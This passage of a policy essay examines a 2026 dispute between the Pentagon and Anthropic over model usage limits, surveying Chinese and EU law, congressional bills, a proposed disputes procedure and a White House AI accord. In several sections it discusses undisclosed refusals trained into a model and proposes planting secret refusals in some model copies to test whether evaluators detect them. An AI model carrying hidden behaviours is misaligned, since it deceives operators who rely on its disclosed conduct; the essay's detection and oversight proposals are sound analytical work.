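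When the United States tried to keep Huawei out of other countries' phone networks, a public argument began over how much Chinese law requires of companies. In 2018 a Chinese law firm working for Huawei argued that no Chinese law lets the government order a company to put a backdoor in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the wording matters less than whether a company could refuse in practice, and that the firm had not shown that a company could. Clarke has the better argument. No company is publicly known to have defeated such a demand in a Chinese court, although a successful refusal would probably stay secret too.

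The Chinese state also decides many of a model's limits itself. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must keep it from producing content that threatens national security or undermines the socialist system. A developer can have its own safety policy, but it can do little to make the state follow it. This arrangement avoids a public fight like the one in the United States, and a commander would not have to wait for a judge. But nobody outside the state can test whether a demand is wise, even when the developer knows the model is not ready.

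### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. If a police force later uses a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. The exclusion refers to AI systems, so a developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU probably still has to follow the Act's rules for such models, even if an army is among its customers. But those rules do not cover whether the army must accept the developer's terms.

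National security remains the responsibility of each EU member state, so a dispute like Anthropic's would mostly go to national courts. In France, for example, an emergency judge has 48 hours to rule on a claim that an authority is seriously and obviously violating a fundamental freedom. A disagreement about contract terms probably would not meet that high standard.

In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applies when a government makes communications companies keep or hand over their customers' data, even if the government invokes national security. The ruling does not cover what an intelligence agency does with its own equipment and data, which would include running an AI model on records it already has.

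The other situation, in which a government excludes a supplier as a security risk, is much closer to the designation of Anthropic. A 2009 EU directive on defence procurement allows a government to exclude a supplier that is not reliable enough to rule out risks to national security, and to rely on secret evidence to do so. The directive does not require the supplier to be an adversary or to intend harm, so a European ministry might find it easier than the Pentagon did to exclude a developer over its safety limits. But the supplier can challenge the exclusion before an independent review body, which can suspend the award of the contract. A government can avoid the directive if it shows that its essential security interests require this, and it would be most likely to try when buying AI for secret military work.

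## What would a working procedure look like?

A supplier excluded by a European ministry can usually go to an independent review body. In the main American proposals of 2026, members of Congress wrote bills about what the Pentagon may do with AI, while trade associations wanted it to follow its existing procurement rules. Either approach would have narrowed the dispute with Anthropic, but neither would have created an independent body to hear it before the Pentagon acted.

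### Bills in Congress

Three senators introduced bills that would put limits like Anthropic's into law, according to MeriTalk. The House of Representatives included narrower measures in its version of the annual defence authorisation bill.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Senator Elissa Slotkin | Bar the Pentagon from using AI to authorise nuclear launches, to carry out lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorisation, or for mass surveillance | Introduced |
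| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Give a designated human commander final authority over any use of force involving autonomous or semi-autonomous AI weapons | Introduced |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Senator Kirsten Gillibrand | Restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for domestic surveillance, nuclear weapons and fully autonomous weapons | Introduced |
| AI incident reporting | House Armed Services Committee | Track and fix failures of AI systems across the Pentagon | In the defence bill the committee approved on 4 June |
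| Ombudsman for intellectual property | House Armed Services Committee | Offer voluntary consultation when the Pentagon and a contractor disagree about rights in data or software | In the House defence bill as of July |

A statute like Slotkin's could have prevented most of the dispute if Congress had passed it before January 2026. "Any lawful use" would then have excluded mass surveillance and drone strikes that no person had authorised, so the Pentagon could have had its clause and Anthropic could have had most of its limits. Slotkin blamed Congress, which she said "has not put clear limits" on AI in lethal weapons, according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026).

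All three sponsors are Democrats in a Congress that Republicans control, and any bill not passed before that Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. The defence bill has better prospects, because Congress passes one every year. The House committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. By mid-October the full House had passed a version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, as Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to add robust limits on military AI in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

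Congress could also take smaller steps. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) suggests turning Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, into law, so that the department could not rewrite it alone. It also lists requiring more notifications to Congress and refusing to fund particular uses of AI as options.

The ombudsman is the closest thing in these bills to a disputes procedure. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists it among the House provisions. The committee chairman's earlier draft proposed formal mediation. *HASC advances right to repair proposal, industry pushes back* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported that Representative Sara Jacobs called that draft "a loophole with a help desk". She thought contractors could tie up the Pentagon by claiming that almost anything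 was a trade secret. A mediator for AI disputes would face the same problem if a developer could call any commercial preference a safety limit.

The committee also adopted an amendment that would give the Pentagon "government-purpose rights" in software delivered under its contracts, unless the contractor justified tighter terms. These rights would let the Pentagon use the software for any government purpose. For an AI model, that could amount to much of what the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic. A developer could probably keep its own terms by showing that it built the model with private money, and a model that runs in a supplier's cloud might not count as delivered software. According to Field, the Senate committee's version covers only noncommercial products and services.

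### Proposals from outside Congress

TechNet and three other trade associations asked the Washington court to hold the Pentagon to the existing rules on notice and reply. They argued that if an agency can treat a contract dispute as a supply chain risk, "the procurement framework Congress built protects no one". The court's majority excused the missing notice. An industry group quoted in NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down* wanted the parties to keep negotiating and the Pentagon to save such designations for "genuine emergencies". But the only deadline for negotiation was the one Hegseth set, and there was nobody to decide the dispute when talks failed.

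Another approach is to keep procurement powers separate from sanctions. Just Security's *What Hegseth's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn't Mean* points out that Congress writes broad bans explicitly when it wants them. Section 889 of the 2019 defence act stops the government from doing business with companies that merely use certain Chinese telecoms equipment. Section 3252 contains no such ban, so the article argues that Congress should stop Hegseth from using it as a sanction.

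Before the 27 February deadline, congressional committees were asked by letter to summon Hegseth, request documents from the Pentagon and four AI developers, and require regular reports on AI in classified systems, according to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026). Hearings might have exposed the Pentagon's mistake about remote access to Claude, but they could not have bound either side.

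### Notice and a reply

A fuller procedure could include notice, a technical panel, a graduated response, a deadline for the courts, and rules on service while the dispute is pending. Each would have changed the events of 2026, some more than others.

Section 4713 already gives a supplier notice and 30 days to reply, but the Pentagon used the section's exception for urgent cases. Congress could let an agency act before the supplier replies only when the harm might happen during those 30 days, and require courts to cancel a decision if the agency skipped the notice without that reason. It could apply the same rule to Section 3252 and to orders covering many agencies.

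If the Pentagon had sent Anthropic Michael's memorandum of 2 March as a draft, Anthropic could have corrected his claim about remote access by 1 April. The Pentagon would then probably have had to base its decision on future versions of Claude, as it later did in court. A confidential notice would also have spared contractors weeks of working out what Hegseth's post meant.

Hegseth might have excluded Anthropic anyway, as the Washington majority believed. To make the reply more likely to change the decision, Congress could also require someone other than the negotiator to assess the risk.

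### A technical panel with security clearances

Independent specialists with clearance to see classified material could report on the disputed facts, also within 30 days. The government already works to a similar timetable for security assessments of advanced models. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can voluntarily give it access to these models up to 30 days before release, MeriTalk reported.

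In 2026 such a panel could have checked within days whether Anthropic had any way to access a deployed copy of Claude. The panel would have needed longer to find out whether the Pentagon's tests would catch an undisclosed refusal. It could have trained secret refusals into some copies of a model, mixed them with ordinary copies and counted how many of the altered copies the testers found.

Neither court had a figure like that, which would have helped with their disagreement over how much proof the Pentagon needed. The Pentagon would have struggled to show that excluding Anthropic was necessary if the testers had found 19 of the 20 altered copies, but its fear would have looked much more reasonable if they had found only five.

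The panel would have been less useful on the two limits. It would have had no particular weapon to assess, so at most it could have suggested ending the ban for each weapon that passed the Pentagon's own review, once the panel had seen the results. On surveillance, it could have counted Claude's errors but not decided how much the law should allow.

### A response in steps

Congress could list, in order, the less intrusive measures that an agency must rule out before an exclusion, and require the agency to explain why they would not work.

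| Step | What the agency would have to show | What it would have meant in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the supplier, with its help | Nothing beyond a preference for someone else | Anthropic loses its direct contracts |
| Refuse new versions until they pass extra tests | A specific doubt about updates | The military keeps the Claude models it has already tested |
| Exclude the supplier from named sensitive systems, including subcontracts | Testing would not remove the risk | Contractors remove Claude from weapons and command systems |
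| Exclude the supplier from all the agency's systems | A list of sensitive systems would leave a serious gap | The Section 4713 exclusion |
| Bar the supplier across the government | Misconduct or an equally serious cause, after a debarment hearing | Much of Trump's directive |

Anthropic would have lost little money if the government had replaced it in an orderly way. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho compare the Pentagon agreement, worth at most $200 million, with the company's annualised revenue of $14 billion in February. They found only one contract with the company on the government's spending website, a State Department award of $18,960.

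The Pentagon might not have lost much time either. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that an official conceded in February that the military would find it hard to replace Claude quickly, because competitors were "just behind" in specialised government uses. Even with the designation in force, replacing it took until October.

But replacing the direct supplier does not remove Claude from other companies' products, and the majority reasonably called a system-by-system review slow and expensive. An agency should therefore be able to skip steps when it has evidence about the specific supplier. The general opacity of AI models would not be enough, because the Pentagon's chosen replacements are opaque too.

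### A deadline for the judges

Congress could require one court to hear every challenge to a supply chain exclusion and to rule within 60 days. For comparison, the surveillance court normally has 30 days to decide a serious challenge to a directive. Anthropic sued on 9 March, so the 60-day deadline would have fallen on 8 May, when contractors still had almost four months to finish removing Claude.

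Under the earlier invented figures for the cost of delay, a two-month wait would reduce the expected cost of refusing to $120 million. That is less than the $150 million expected cost of giving in, so a developer with a good case could afford to bring it.

A deadline needs a consequence if the court misses it. For example, the exclusion could lapse, while the agency remained free to refuse new versions of the model. Judges would dislike this, with some reason, because they would have only a few weeks to understand an unfamiliar technology. But they would at least have the supplier's reply and the panel's report to start from.

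A fixed deadline speeds up a decision without improving it, and Anthropic might not have gained from this change. If the only court had been the one in Washington, the company could have lost in May and never won in California.

### Keeping the service running

While a challenge is pending, both sides could keep to their existing contract. The developer would keep supplying the version in use without adding limits, and would help with any move to another supplier. The government would respect the existing limits and pay as usual. A new deployment such as GenAI.mil has no existing terms to preserve, so the Pentagon could leave it on hold or buy another model.

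This part would have made less difference in 2026 than the others. KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that, after the designation, Amodei said it was a priority that soldiers not lose "important tools in the middle of major combat operations". The Pentagon kept using Claude into the autumn. But it was relying on Anthropic's goodwill, and another supplier might have been less helpful.

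Interim rules could also have replaced the telephone call that Michael objected to. A commander who urgently needed a forbidden use could authorise it in writing for a limited time and report it to the panel within a few days. The military would not have to wait for the supplier, and the supplier would learn that someone had crossed the limit. But Anthropic would have to accept a limit that its customer could suspend. The panel would have to report the number of emergencies to Congress, because the limit would mean very little if commanders declared one every week.

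### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the Washington ruling, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding".

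Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also promises to use an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to put an independent board committee in charge of the whole arrangement.

The auditor assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. "Intended" presumably means intended by the company. If Anthropic trained Claude not to select targets, and Claude declined to select them, the safeguard would pass the audit. The Pentagon would still object, because it disagreed with what Anthropic intended.

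The auditor reports to the company's board committee and has no power over the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe one method of testing. Basu (2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

None of the commitments covers cases where a government wants a safeguard removed, and none limits what the government may do to a company that refuses. Amodei signed the accord while the Pentagon was excluding his company, and the exclusion stayed in force afterwards.

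The audits could still help with the Pentagon's fear of hidden changes. A developer could give its auditor and the military the same list of intended refusals, and the auditor could check for refusals that are not on the list. The accord does not require this, though it says that turning the commitments into law may eventually make sense. An interagency Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026). That report, expected in early February 2027, would be a natural place to propose a disputes procedure.

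### Speed and secrecy in wartime

The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reported that Michael described a space-based interceptor at a Senate hearing in May that might hit a Chinese missile in the first 90 seconds after launch. No panel could rule in that time, and nobody could renegotiate a contract, so the parties would have to settle the terms before the weapon went into service.

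A better objection is that wars create new uses faster than a panel can study them. Michael told the senators that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran, and that he expected the policy to change more often in future. The Pentagon had also asked to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. A panel that had to approve every weapon bought with that budget would soon have a backlog. It should therefore take only disputes that a supplier and the Pentagon cannot settle themselves.

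In 2026 the government filed its whole record on the Section 3252 designation publicly, and Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, so secrecy was less of an obstacle than one might expect. But a dispute about a particular weapon would involve classified test results, which a cleared panel and a judge could read in private. The public would see only a summary and would have to trust the panel and the judge without being able to check their work.

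### Civilian command and capture by industry

The Pentagon said in March that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Amodei answered that Anthropic's limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to KIOS. The Pentagon's objection would also apply to a panel with the power to forbid a weapon, even if no vendor sat on it, because voters cannot remove the panel's members.

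The panel's report should therefore be advisory. The secretary would have to answer it in writing before imposing a sanction, and a court would rule only on whether the sanction was lawful. The secretary would still decide how to fight and whose products to buy. This protects civilian command, but it also means the Pentagon could reject a report that supported Anthropic's limit and buy a model without the limit.

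Capture by industry is harder to prevent. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them. Employees of OpenAI, Google and xAI could not credibly have judged Anthropic's exclusion, because their companies stood to gain from it. The Pentagon's specialists would not be independent either, because they work for the customer. University researchers and scientists from government laboratories would be better choices, but some would need a developer's help to access its models. The panel should also avoid relying on standards that developers write for themselves. Under the White House accord, the companies will meet regularly to write such standards.

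### Why not just change suppliers?

If the military always has several models to choose from, a developer can keep its limits and the military can buy from someone else, without a panel or a special deadline for judges. The Pentagon got what it wanted from other companies. *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said xAI had accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification before the ultimatum. The defence contractor Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from losing Claude because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models. The House defence bill would make future changes easier by speeding up the approval of new models.

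This is the best argument against an elaborate procedure, and it holds for purchasing. But the Pentagon did more than change suppliers. Anthropic needed protection from the designation, and the existence of other suppliers did not provide it.

Congress could make a modest reform by specifying that a contract term is not a supply chain risk merely because the government dislikes it. To address the Pentagon's legitimate worry, the same law could require developers to disclose every refusal they deliberately train into a model for the military. These changes would leave the government free to buy elsewhere and remove much of the need for a separate forum, as long as another supplier was ready. No other supplier was ready in February 2026, when Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks.
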